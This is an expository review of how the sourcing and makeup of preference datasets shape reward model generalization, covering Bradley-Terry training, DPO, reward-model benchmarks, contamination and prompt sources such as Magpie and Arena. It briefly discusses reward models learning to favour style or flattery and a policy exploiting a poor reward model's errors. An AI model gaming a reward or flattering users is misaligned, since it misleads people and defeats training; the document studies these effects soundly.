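# How the Composition and Sourcing of Preference Data Shape Reward Model Generalization

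## What a reward model learns from preference pairs

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score instead of text. The score should be higher for responses that people would prefer. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because nobody has managed to write down a formula for a good answer. People can still pick the better of two answers, and Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that this is far easier than writing a good one.

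Developers use the trained reward model to improve the answers of a language model, called the *policy*. In *best-of-N* sampling, they draw N responses from the policy and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they train the policy to produce higher-scoring responses, usually with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO) and a penalty that keeps the policy close to the model it started from.

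A reward model has to score responses that its training data did not contain. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, distinguish two kinds of mismatch. Under prompt shift, the new prompts come from a different distribution than the training prompts. Under response shift, the prompts are of the same kind but the responses come from a different source, such as another model. PPO itself causes response shift, because the policy keeps changing while the reward model stays fixed. A reward model is said to *transfer* if it still ranks responses correctly under such shifts, and whether it does depends heavily on the pairs it was trained on.

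### One pair, from prompt to score

Suppose the prompt asks whether two common medicines are safe to take together. One response is cautious, admits some uncertainty and includes a warning for people with kidney disease. The other is shorter and omits the warning. (The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) has a similar pair.) A labeller marks a preference, often on a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". The dataset builder then usually discards the strength of the preference and keeps only its direction. The resulting *preference pair* consists of the prompt, the *chosen* response and the *rejected* response.

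As Lambert notes, both responses in a pair may be wrong, and "chosen" means only that one is clearer, safer or less wrong than the other.

To get a model that can score the pair, developers typically copy an existing language model and swap its final layers for a linear layer with one output, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, describe. What connects scores to labels is a piece of statistics from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and puts the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Write each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score, and the probability that response 1 beats response 2 becomes

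$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual label:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Suppose the cautious answer scores 1.2 and the short one 0.2. The model then predicts that the cautious answer wins with probability $\sigma(1.2 - 0.2) = 0.73$. The loss is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$ if the labeller chose the cautious answer and $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$ if the labeller chose the short one. Training lowers the loss by raising the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The gradient shrinks as the chosen answer's lead grows. At a lead of 3, the predicted probability is already 0.95 and the loss is 0.05.

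Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would have given the same probability and the same loss, because adding a constant to every score changes neither (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). A score of 1.2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt.

Using the Bradley-Terry model for preference data raises a reasonable worry. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) observe that the model suits games in which players are matched against one another, whereas a preference dataset compares any given response with very few others. A chess player can be rated on a record of games, but a response often appears in only one comparison. Its score therefore has to come mostly from features it shares with responses in other pairs, which makes the composition of the dataset important.

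### Only the difference within a pair counts

The loss contains the two scores only through their difference, and the consequences go further than the arbitrary constant. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, work out what one training step does to the score of some response the model has never seen. They assume that the language model's internal representations stay fixed and only the final linear layer learns. Let $h^+$ and $h^-$ be the representations of the chosen and rejected responses (each a long list of numbers) and $\bar h$ that of the new response. The new response's score then changes by

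$$\Delta r = \eta \, g \, \langle \bar h,\; h^+ - h^- \rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the probability that the model had wrongly given to the rejected response, 0.27 in the example above. The score rises if the new response resembles the chosen one more than the rejected one. Whatever $h^+$ and $h^-$ have in common drops out of the subtraction. If both answers about the medicines are polite, the pair carries next to no information about politeness, however much the labeller valued it. In practice developers train the whole network, which adds further terms to the formula, but in experiments of that kind Razin and colleagues still found the behaviour that the simple version predicts.

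The other half of the consequence concerns what does differ. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, take the case where the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two distributions, $p_+$ and $p_-$. They prove that Bradley-Terry training, given enough data and a flexible enough model, arrives at

$$r(x,y) = \ln \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

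up to a constant. The score of a response is a measure of how much more often it turns up among the chosen than among the rejected. Nothing in the formula refers to the reason for the label.

An invented example shows how much this allows. Suppose a strong model writes all the chosen responses and a weak model all the rejected ones, and 60% of the strong model's responses contain a bulleted list against 20% of the weak model's. Suppose also that lists have nothing to do with anything else in the text. A list then adds $\ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10$ to the score, and the lack of one adds $\ln(0.4/0.8) = -0.69$. Given two responses alike in everything but the list, the reward model predicts that the one with the list wins 86% of the time, although no labeller ever expressed a view on lists. (Machine learning researchers call reliance on such an incidental feature shortcut learning.)

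The medicine pair has the same problem on a smaller scale. The chosen response is longer, more hedged and more complete, and the single label doesn't show which of these differences mattered. The model can learn that only from other pairs, in which a short answer beats a long one or a confident answer beats a hedged one.

The theorem requires the two responses to be independent, and in real pairs they often are not. For example, when someone makes the chosen response by editing the rejected one, the Bradley-Terry form may not fit the data at all, and training then finds the closest fit that the form allows. Pukdee and colleagues show that this fit is closest on average over the comparisons in the dataset, each weighted by how often it occurs. A kind of comparison that never occurs has no weight, so the model's behaviour on it depends on how training on the other comparisons generalizes.

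They also name two quantities that govern how accurately a reward model ranks new responses. The *margin* is the size of the gaps between scores. When a gap is wide, the ranking stays correct despite some estimation error. *Connectivity* is low when two scoring functions could nearly agree on every comparison in the training data and still disagree badly on the test responses, so the training pairs do not determine how to rank those responses.

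To test whether this happens in practice, the team trained linear reward heads on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback contains general instruction-following comparisons, while HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF lean towards safety comparisons. The fourth dataset is Stanford Human Preferences (SHP).

| Training pairs | Margin | Connectivity to the test set (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
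|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins of the four datasets, yet it beats both safety-heavy datasets by about four points, which fits the idea that its comparisons cover more of what the test contains. UltraFeedback's win is less informative because the test resembles its own data. Four datasets is a small sample, and HH-RLHF is no more accurate than PKU-SafeRLHF despite its larger margin and higher connectivity (the difference in accuracy is about the size of the noise). The test labels came from another reward model, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that model. Still, changing only the dataset, with the base model, the loss and the number of pairs held fixed, produced an eight-point spread, which is a fair first indication of how much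 the data can matter.

### What a dataset builder decides

Anyone who assembles preference pairs makes at least six decisions, deliberately or by default.

- Prompts: which questions and tasks the pairs cover, and whether users, paid writers or models produce them.
- Response writers: which models or people produce the two responses.
- Contrast within a pair: how far apart the two responses are, and in what respects.
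- Labeller: a person, an AI judge (a language model with instructions to compare or rate responses), or an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.
- Quantity: how many pairs to collect, and how many to keep after discarding or relabelling the doubtful ones.
- Mixture: in what proportions to combine different kinds of pair, or whole datasets.

A response is *on-policy* if it is sampled from the policy itself or from the checkpoint where the policy's training will start, and *off-policy* if it comes from another model or a person. Reinforcement learning researchers use "on-policy" more strictly, for data from the very latest version of the policy, but Lambert explains that for preference data the term also covers the current family of models. The usual argument for on-policy pairs is that models write differently from one another, so it is better to train a reward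 model on the kind of writing it will later score.

Best-of-N sampling can also create contrast within preference pairs. The dataset builder samples N responses to a prompt, has a labeller pick the best, and pairs it with either the worst or a random one of the others. A larger N improves the chosen response, but Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) argue in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* that this alone does not ensure better data. A larger N widens the margins, but it also crowds the chosen responses near the top of the quality range and leaves few comparisons among middling responses. A reward model depends on which comparisons the dataset contains as well as on how good its best responses are.

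### Why DPO results are indirect evidence

Much of the published work on preference data trains no reward model. It uses *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 and which trains the policy on the preference pairs directly. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry loss and changes what goes into it. The score of a response becomes

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

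where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from and $\beta$ is a constant. Training raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, and the policy doubles as an *implicit* reward model.

DPO and reward modeling are closely related in theory. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives for DPO the same log ratio of chosen to rejected distributions that Pukdee and colleagues derive for reward models. DPO results are therefore relevant to reward models, but only as indirect evidence, for two reasons.

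Most DPO studies measure the quality of the policy's responses, which can improve through imitation. Pan and colleagues show this in a special case: with $\beta = 1$ and rejected responses drawn from the starting model, the ideal DPO policy reproduces the distribution of chosen responses. (This value of $\beta$ is extreme; Lin and colleagues used 0.03.) Consistent with this, their experiments found that better chosen responses consistently improved the policy, while the quality of rejected responses made little difference. These findings may not apply to reward models, because a reward model has to distinguish the chosen response from others, and the rejected response provides half of the information for that task. Pan and colleagues also cite earlier comparisons in which DPO was more sensitive than PPO to data quality and to mismatch between the data and the base model.

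The other reason is that the two kinds of reward model generalize differently even when the test is the same. Razin and colleagues trained both on identical pairs, in which the chosen response agreed with a statement and the rejected one disagreed, and then tested them on paraphrases. The explicit reward models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. The implicit ones ranked about 2% correctly, far worse than guessing. An implicit model's score is computed from the probabilities of particular tokens (words or pieces of words), and raising the probability of one expression of agreement can lower the probability of another that would fit in the same place.

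The gap is smaller on ordinary datasets. Lin and colleagues found that the explicit model was more accurate in only 52% of experiments when tested on held-out data from the training source. On data from other sources, it was more accurate in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and 7% at worst. The explicit model also led to a better policy. When they used each kind of reward model to label new pairs for two further rounds of DPO, the resulting policies won 13.9% of comparisons against GPT-4 with the explicit model and 11.1% with the implicit one.

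Marking DPO results down by a fixed amount would not correct for this, because the gap between implicit and explicit reward models is not steady. When Razin and colleagues trained on general chat data and tested on mathematics and code, the implicit models did as well as the explicit ones or better. Which kind does better depends on how the test differs from the training pairs, and that difference changes from one data study to the next.

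## How transfer is measured and where the tests mislead

A claim that one dataset transfers better than another is only as reliable as the test behind it. Researchers use four kinds of test, which differ greatly in the resources they require and in how closely they resemble real use. Nearly all the results below come from explicit reward models, so they are direct evidence of how reward models generalize.

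The easiest test is accuracy on held-out pairs. The dataset builder sets some pairs aside before training and later counts how often the reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. Random guessing gives 50%. This test shows whether training worked, but it is poor evidence of transfer because the held-out pairs have the same kinds of prompts, response writers and labellers as the training pairs. A reward model that has learned to score bulleted lists higher will do well if the chosen responses in the held-out pairs also tend to contain lists. Held-out pairs alone would not have revealed the advantage of explicit reward models that Lin and colleagues found.

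A *pairwise benchmark* applies the same measure to pairs from other sources, ideally with new prompts and new response writers. It still tests each pair separately, whereas best-of-N sampling requires the reward model to find one good response among many and fails if a single bad response scores highest.

Best-of-N tests measure this directly. In the benchmark version, the candidates are fixed and the tester knows which one should win. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) builds pairs and lists from the same pool of responses, and the lists were much harder. Starling-RM-34B, an open reward model, ranked 77.4% of the helpfulness pairs correctly but put the winner first in only 60.4% of the lists. In the other version, the tester runs best-of-N sampling with a real policy, for example on mathematics problems, and counts the correct answers.

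Of the four tests, training a policy with PPO is the closest to how most developers intend to use a reward model, and the only one in which the responses change in reaction to the reward model. But it takes a lot of time and computing power. In *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), running the benchmark on a reward model with 8 billion parameters took about eight minutes, while each PPO run took two days on 16 GPUs.

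### The benchmarks

Research on preference data often uses the same six benchmarks. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested a family of reward models from Skywork AI on all six, which they count as seven because PPE has two parts with separate scores.

| Benchmark | Contents | Where the right answers come from | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 comparisons from 23 sources, covering chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning | Semi-automatic construction with manual checks | 50% |
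| RewardBench 2 | About 1,870 prompts, mostly from real users, covering factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, focus and ties | Automatic checks, AI judges and manual checks | 25% (one correct response in four) |
| RM-Bench | Nearly identical responses in chat, mathematics, code and safety, with controlled differences in style | Small errors inserted into one response | 50% |
| PPE | 16,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, plus 32 responses to each of a set of questions with checkable answers | User votes in one part, known answers in the other | 50% on pairs |
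| RMB | Over 18,000 pairs, plus best-of-N lists, from real users' prompts in 49 scenarios | GPT-4 ratings | 50% on pairs, at most 33% on lists |
| JudgeBench | Pairs on difficult questions of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code | Known answers | 50% |

Interpreting a score requires knowing the benchmark's guessing level. A score of 60% is close to guessing on JudgeBench but far above it on RewardBench 2. A reward model that guessed would average roughly 45 across all seven scores.

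People do not fully agree with the benchmarks' labels, which also limits what high scores can show. Zhou and colleagues asked three annotators to judge a sample of pairs again. The annotators agreed with RMB's labels on 75.4% of helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of harmlessness pairs, and with RewardBench's on 74.8% and 89.1%. Some of the disagreement will be the annotators' mistakes, but a reward model that matches over 90% of RewardBench's chat labels agrees with the labels more often than these annotators did. It is then hard to tell whether the score reflects good judgment or familiarity with the benchmark's conventions.

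Benchmark scores also depend on how the bad responses were obtained. For the factuality questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tried both collecting models' ordinary mistakes and instructing models to insert subtle errors. Reward models did worst when all the wrong answers were ordinary mistakes. Those are the mistakes a policy will make in practice, so a benchmark full of inserted errors overstates how well reward models will perform. RewardBench 2 contains both types, with slightly more inserted errors, because ordinary mistakes alone would have left too few questions. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the model they were built on. A benchmark with responses from only one model family would give reward models from that family an advantage, so RewardBench 2 uses responses from 20 models.

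RM-Bench shows that reward models can favor style over correctness, a weakness that the first RewardBench largely misses. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a leading open model of the previous generation, scored 94.3% on RewardBench. On RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues found that it ranked 71.9% of pairs correctly when the styles matched, but only 42.1% of the hard pairs, in which the wrong answer has the more attractive style. The second figure is worse than guessing, so style was outweighing content.

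### How well a benchmark predicts best-of-N and PPO results

Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with both kinds of use. For best-of-N, they sampled 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an Allen Institute for AI model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. The prompts came from seven existing test sets in areas such as mathematics, code and factual knowledge. For each of 113 reward models, they measured how good its top-scoring responses were. Across the reward models, the benchmark score and the best-of-N result had a correlation of 0.87.

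The 0.87 correlation is strong support for using the benchmark to separate good reward models from bad ones, but weaker support for reading much into a gap of a few points, because a high correlation over a wide range doesn't guarantee that models with similar scores are ranked correctly. For example, one reward model with a benchmark score of 60.0 reached 53.6 in best-of-N selection, while another with 68.7 reached 52.4. The correlation was also measured with only one, rather weak, generator. Malik and colleagues tried stronger ones and found that too many of the 16 responses were already correct for the reward model to make much difference.

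The PPO results look quite different. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models and averaged each resulting policy's scores over nine tasks. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1.

| Reward models | Runs | RewardBench 2 score | Policy score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu models, with training prompts that match the PPO prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
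| The same, but deliberately trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Built on a Tulu model, with other training prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

In the nine matched runs, reward models whose benchmark scores differed by almost 19 points produced policies that performed practically the same. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest score, 55.6. The benchmark did identify the sabotaged reward models, so it works as a check for serious faults, but scores above about 50 did not predict PPO results in this setup.

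Better preference data may still make a difference to a policy. A policy trained with DPO on the same Tulu preference data scored 60.3, so all nine runs may have hit a limit set more by the starting model and the tasks than by the reward model. Malik and colleagues also report the best intermediate checkpoint of each policy over a range of training settings. This is a sensible way to compare what reward models can achieve, but it hides any later decline, including the decline that would be expected if a policy exploited a poor reward model's errors.

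Of the 17 reward models, the three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at best-of-N selection, but they barely improved the policy in PPO. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and the problem remained. They conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy, and that developers should copy the recipe of a top-scoring reward model instead of downloading it.

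Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT share a pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ in their later training, so describing this mismatch as "different base models" is slightly misleading. Malik and colleagues tested no reward model with a different tokenizer, which excluded most other model families. If even this difference in later training can ruin a PPO run, comparisons of datasets have to hold the starting model fixed.

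It is unclear how general the effect is, because Liu and colleagues got good results from mismatched models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on example answers and then trained it with reinforcement learning, using their own reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This is much the same mismatch, yet the policy's average over four tests of open-ended chat rose from 33.2 to 40.9. The same reward model raised a policy from an unrelated family, Qwen2.5-7B, from 40.0 to 52.3. They did not test a matched reward model of equal quality, so there may still be a penalty for mismatch, though evidently not one large enough to cancel the benefit. The two studies also used different prompts and tests, which may explain part of the disagreement. Accuracy also does not measure how widely a reward model's scores are spread. Malik and colleagues cite work by Razin, Wang and others in which the variance of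 the scores over the policy's own responses affected training, as did the reward model's accuracy.

### RewardBench scores that did not carry over

RewardBench was the first benchmark for reward models, and developers have had the most time to optimize for it. Liu and colleagues compared the scores of 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and newer benchmarks. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, results on the newer benchmarks sometimes improved, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same.

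Two of their models show how far apart the scores can drift:

| | FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | QRM-Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 84.7 | 94.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.9 | 76.7 |
| PPE, user votes | 63.1 | 52.3 |
| PPE, correctness | 61.1 | 54.8 |
| RMB | 70.2 | 53.4 |
| RM-Bench | 70.5 | 65.9 |
| JudgeBench | 59.9 | 57.5 |

Anyone choosing by RewardBench would pick the second model, even though it is worse on five of the other six scores and not far above guessing on several of them. The second model also scores much higher on RewardBench 2. That version is harder and uses new prompts, but this example suggests it has some of the same biases as the original, so it should not be the only test either.

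One likely reason for the divergence is that the leading models are so similar. Liu and colleagues report that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench use the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. When one recipe scores well, other developers adapt it, and their models pick up its particular fit to the benchmark. Consistent with this, Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed more closely for reward models they had trained themselves than for other developers' models. They suspect that those developers had tuned their models to the first version.

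A reward model can score high on RewardBench and also transfer well. The strongest model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* scored 97.8 on RewardBench and at least 79.8 on each of the other six benchmarks. Together, these scores are better evidence of transfer than the RewardBench score alone.

### Training prompts that also appear in the test

A model can also score high because its training data contains part of the test, a problem known as contamination. This affected Skywork's first preference dataset, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues assembled from about 80,000 public pairs (*Skywork-Reward*, 2024). After the dataset was released, the RewardBench team warned them that about 5,000 prompts seemed to overlap with the benchmark.

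Most of these prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset in which Llama 3.1 405B wrote both the prompts and the responses. The dataset builders gave the model only the opening marker of a conversation and let it continue with a plausible user question. The RewardBench team suspected that Llama had seen the benchmark's prompts in training and was reproducing them. If so, dataset builders can end up with benchmark prompts in their data without copying them from the benchmark.

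A standard script counts a training prompt as contaminated if it shares a run of at least seven words with a RewardBench prompt. By this measure, Skywork's dataset had 5,402 contaminated prompts. Other collections had them too, including Preference 700K, a widely used mixture of about 700,000 pairs, which had 15,349. Liu and colleagues removed the affected Magpie Ultra pairs and retrained their two reward models. The RewardBench score of the Llama-based model rose from 92.5 to 93.1, and that of the Gemma-based model from 93.8 to 94.3, although one would expect the removal to lower both scores.

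Their explanation is that the removed pairs may have expressed preferences at odds with those in RewardBench, but they did not test it. There are also less interesting explanations. The retraining used a small validation set to decide when to stop, so the missing pairs may not have been the only change. The removal was incomplete as well. It left 445 contaminated training prompts, and these still matched 460 prompts in RewardBench, down from 673. (Removing every remaining match made almost no further difference to the scores.)

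A shared prompt is also a fairly weak kind of leak. The training pairs had responses from Llama and labels from another reward model, so they did not reveal which response is labeled better in RewardBench. The result therefore does not make contamination that includes responses and labels less concerning.

The later scores in *Skywork-Reward-V2* make the increase look even less meaningful. After the removal, the average of all seven benchmark scores fell from 70.1 to 69.1 for the Llama-based model and rose from 70.5 to 71.2 for the Gemma-based model. On RM-Bench, the Llama-based model fell by seven points. With one training run per version and changes of that size in both directions, the half-point increase on RewardBench could easily be chance.

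For the second dataset, the Skywork team removed every pair that shared 13 consecutive words with a first-turn prompt in any of the benchmarks. About 23% of the matches were false positives, such as common phrases.

### One reward model for each of about forty datasets

Most studies of preference data compare two or three datasets. Liu and colleagues (2025) collected nearly all the popular open preference datasets from the sharing site Hugging Face. They trained one reward model on each of 39 datasets and one on all of them combined, using the same procedure every time, and scored all 40 models on the seven benchmarks. The models' average scores ranged from 44.8, which is what guessing would give, to 69.4. Because the procedure was identical, it is hard to attribute a spread of almost 25 points to anything except the data.

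Small differences in this ranking mean little. Liu and colleagues trained only once on each dataset, and twelve datasets finished within 1.3 points of the top. In another experiment, they trained reward models on three similarly composed samples of one data pool, and the final scores differed by up to 0.6 points, which gives some idea of the noise. They do not name the base model used in the forty-dataset comparison, so it is also unknown whether the ranking would hold for a different model.

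The same training procedure can give reward models different amounts of training, depending on the size of the dataset. In their development runs, the team made one pass through the data in batches of 256 pairs. If they did so here, a dataset of 8,500 pairs would give about 33 model updates and one of 700,000 pairs about 2,700. A small dataset could then rank low because its model had barely been trained, even if its pairs were good.

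The datasets also overlap. For example, Preference 700K contains UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, which the comparison also includes separately. Some datasets also share a source with a benchmark. The two collections of Chatbot Arena votes get the two highest scores on the part of PPE that consists of Chatbot Arena votes, but for them that part is closer to a held-out test than to a test of transfer.

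The most serious limit is that the datasets differ in size, prompts, responses and labels all at once. HelpSteer2 has fewer than 10,000 pairs, with prompts mostly from conversations users shared, responses from several models and human writers, and labels from people. The Magpie Pro collections have about 100,000 pairs each, with prompts and responses from a single Llama model and labels from a reward model. If a reward model trained on one of these datasets scores higher, the comparison shows that the dataset is better for these benchmarks under this training procedure, but not whether the prompts, the responses, the labels or the number of pairs made the difference.

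## Prompts from real users, paid writers and models

The prompts in a preference dataset determine the tasks on which a reward model is trained to compare answers. If no prompt asks for a poem, the model's scores for poems depend on what carries over from other kinds of writing. Dataset builders take prompts from logs of real conversations, pay people to write them, or generate them with a language model. Public datasets now rely heavily on models. Liu and colleagues report that over 99% of SynPref-40M, the 40 million public pairs assembled for their second series of reward models, have a model-written prompt, model-written responses or both.

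### Logs of real conversations

WildChat and ShareGPT are collections of conversations between people and GPT models. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of WildChat with 652,000 conversations and a version of ShareGPT with 112,000. These logs contain only one response to each prompt, so a dataset builder still needs a second response and a preference label. On Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a visitor types a prompt, two models answer, and the visitor supplies the label by voting for one answer or declaring a tie.

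Real prompts resemble what a deployed policy will face, so the builders of preference datasets and benchmarks both want them, and they get them from the same sources. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 come from unreleased WildChat conversations, and the user votes in PPE come from Chatbot Arena. A reward model trained on WildChat or Arena prompts therefore has an advantage on the benchmark that uses the same source, even if the training data and the benchmark share no prompts.

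A log contains what the users of one service asked, with more from those who used it most. ShareGPT is probably also skewed toward conversations that impressed or amused users, since people tend to share those. Logs may also lack requests that users have learned not to make because chatbots handle them badly.

Many prompts in the public pool are poorly suited to comparing responses. Liu and colleagues found questions so vague that both responses asked for clarification and differed only in phrasing. Xu and colleagues warn that human-written conversations may include toxic content. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used classifiers and manual inspection to find about 3,000 good prompts, then discarded over a third of them after further checks.

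### Prompts from paid workers

Paid workers can fill gaps in the logs, because a developer can tell them what to write. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early example, Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant. Workers talked with a model, compared two possible answers and marked their preference on an eight-point scale.

When a worker labels every turn of a conversation, the conversation usually continues from the response they chose. Every prompt after the first then contains earlier responses that the worker preferred, so these prompts depend partly on the model and on the worker's taste.

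It may also be a mistake to have the same person write the prompt and label the responses. The book credits the researcher John Schulman with raising this question. Someone who puts an opinion into a prompt may prefer the response that agrees with it, and the reward model then learns to score flattery higher. Having someone else label the responses would avoid this, but long conversations become impractical if the writer has to wait for a label at every turn.

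Paid workers write prompts on request, so they may be less likely than people with real problems to leave out context or have half-formed aims. How much this affects transfer is unclear. Liu and colleagues compared forty datasets, but they included only the part of Anthropic's data that concerns harmlessness and attempts to provoke harmful answers, so they report no score for the helpfulness prompts.

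### How Magpie generates prompts

Older methods for generating prompts show a model some human-written examples and ask for more like them. According to Xu and colleagues, the generated prompts are often too similar to the examples and become less varied as the dataset grows.

Magpie uses no examples. It relies on the fixed conversation format that chat models take as input, in which a marker opens the user's turn, the message follows, and further markers close that turn and open the assistant's. Producing preference pairs with Magpie takes four steps.

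1. Give the model only the marker that opens the user's turn. The model continues text, so it writes what would plausibly come next, which is a user's message. Stop when it signals the end of the message.
2. Repeat this many times to get a large set of prompts. Then select a small share of good ones that cover varied tasks.
3. Present each selected prompt to the model in the ordinary way and sample five responses, with some randomness so that they differ.
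4. Score the responses with an existing reward model. The highest-scoring one becomes the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response.

Xu and colleagues made two such datasets of 100,000 examples each, *Air* with Llama 3 8B Instruct and *Pro* with Llama 3 70B Instruct, and used the reward model ArmoRM for the scores. Generating a thousand prompts, each with one response, cost about $0.12 with the 8B model and $1.10 with the 70B model.

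They suspect that the model has partly memorized the distribution of instructions it was trained on. If so, Magpie's prompts are an approximate sample of the developer's private training prompts and share their gaps. This would also fit the RewardBench team's suspicion that Llama had reproduced benchmark prompts in Magpie Ultra.

In the larger pool behind Pro, more than half of the prompts are requests for information. The next most common categories are creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics. Reasoning tasks are rare. A safety classifier flagged under 1% of the data as potentially harmful, which means few of the prompts should be refused. A developer can steer the method with a system message, such as one that describes a chatbot for mathematics or for Chinese speakers.

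How a model generates prompts may matter a good deal. Xu and colleagues also generated a dataset with Llama 3 8B Instruct using Self-Instruct, an older method, and trained a base model to imitate each dataset. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses, the model trained on Magpie data won 22.0% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo after a correction for length, while the one trained on Self-Instruct data won 7.2%. This is weak evidence about reward models because these models were trained by imitation and the Magpie dataset was three times as large.

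### Arena votes and Magpie pairs compared

The forty-dataset comparison includes two collections of Arena votes and four Magpie datasets. The table also shows ArmoRM and HelpSteer3, which NVIDIA describes in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) as human-annotated data across diverse tasks and languages.

| Training data | RewardBench | PPE, user votes | PPE, correctness | RM-Bench | Average of seven scores |
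|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena 100K | 74.5 | 69.4 | 60.3 | 58.4 | 61.7 |
| Arena 55K | 75.0 | 67.1 | 64.0 | 55.6 | 62.5 |
| Magpie Llama 3.1 Pro | 87.7 | 61.7 | 60.0 | 72.1 | 67.0 |
| Magpie Air | 87.8 | 61.7 | 59.4 | 71.0 | 66.8 |
| Magpie Pro | 87.4 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 70.1 | 66.2 |
| Magpie Ultra | 68.1 | 57.6 | 55.4 | 58.6 | 55.5 |
| HelpSteer3 | 87.2 | 65.5 | 59.6 | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| (ArmoRM, for reference) | 90.4 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 69.2 | 67.4 |

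Arena 100K, which uses real users' prompts, has the best score of all forty datasets on user votes. The Arena datasets have an advantage on that test, however, so the score may overstate how much real prompts help a reward model learn what people like. Three of the Magpie datasets, which use synthetic prompts, beat Arena 100K by about five points on average. When the user-vote test is excluded, the best Magpie dataset's lead grows from 5.3 to 7.5 points.

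The bigger problem is that the datasets have different labellers. Arena's labels come from visitors, who may reward an attractive style without checking the content, and RM-Bench was designed to detect that bias. The Air and Pro labels come from ArmoRM. Reward models trained on them score much as ArmoRM does, high on RewardBench and rather low on user votes, so they may have learned mostly to imitate it. The Air and Pro data is also less purely synthetic than it looks, because ArmoRM was trained on Preference 700K, which draws on eight other datasets.

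Other rows also suggest that prompts alone don't explain the results. HelpSteer3 has human labels, yet it does about as well as the Magpie datasets on RM-Bench and clearly better on user votes, so human labels alone don't explain the Arena datasets' weaker results. Arena 55K has the second-highest score of all forty on PPE's correctness test, so its votes do contain information about correctness.

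Magpie Ultra comes second to last in the comparison, although its prompts come from the same method and a much larger model. The gap between the best and worst Magpie datasets is 11.5 points, about twice the gap between the best one and Arena 100K. Whatever the cause, the choice between real and generated prompts matters less here than the other differences between the datasets. To isolate the effect of the prompts, researchers would have to sample responses to Arena and Magpie prompts from the same models and have the same labeller judge them all.

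### Feedback in users' follow-up messages

Arena asks visitors to vote on responses. Ordinary chat logs have no votes, but the user's next message may show what they thought of the response. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on such messages from WildChat.

They first had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, classify 10,000 follow-up messages. About 82% were neutral, meaning they gave no feedback, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. In a sample checked by hand, 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous response. A new request could mean that the response was fine or that the user had given up on it.

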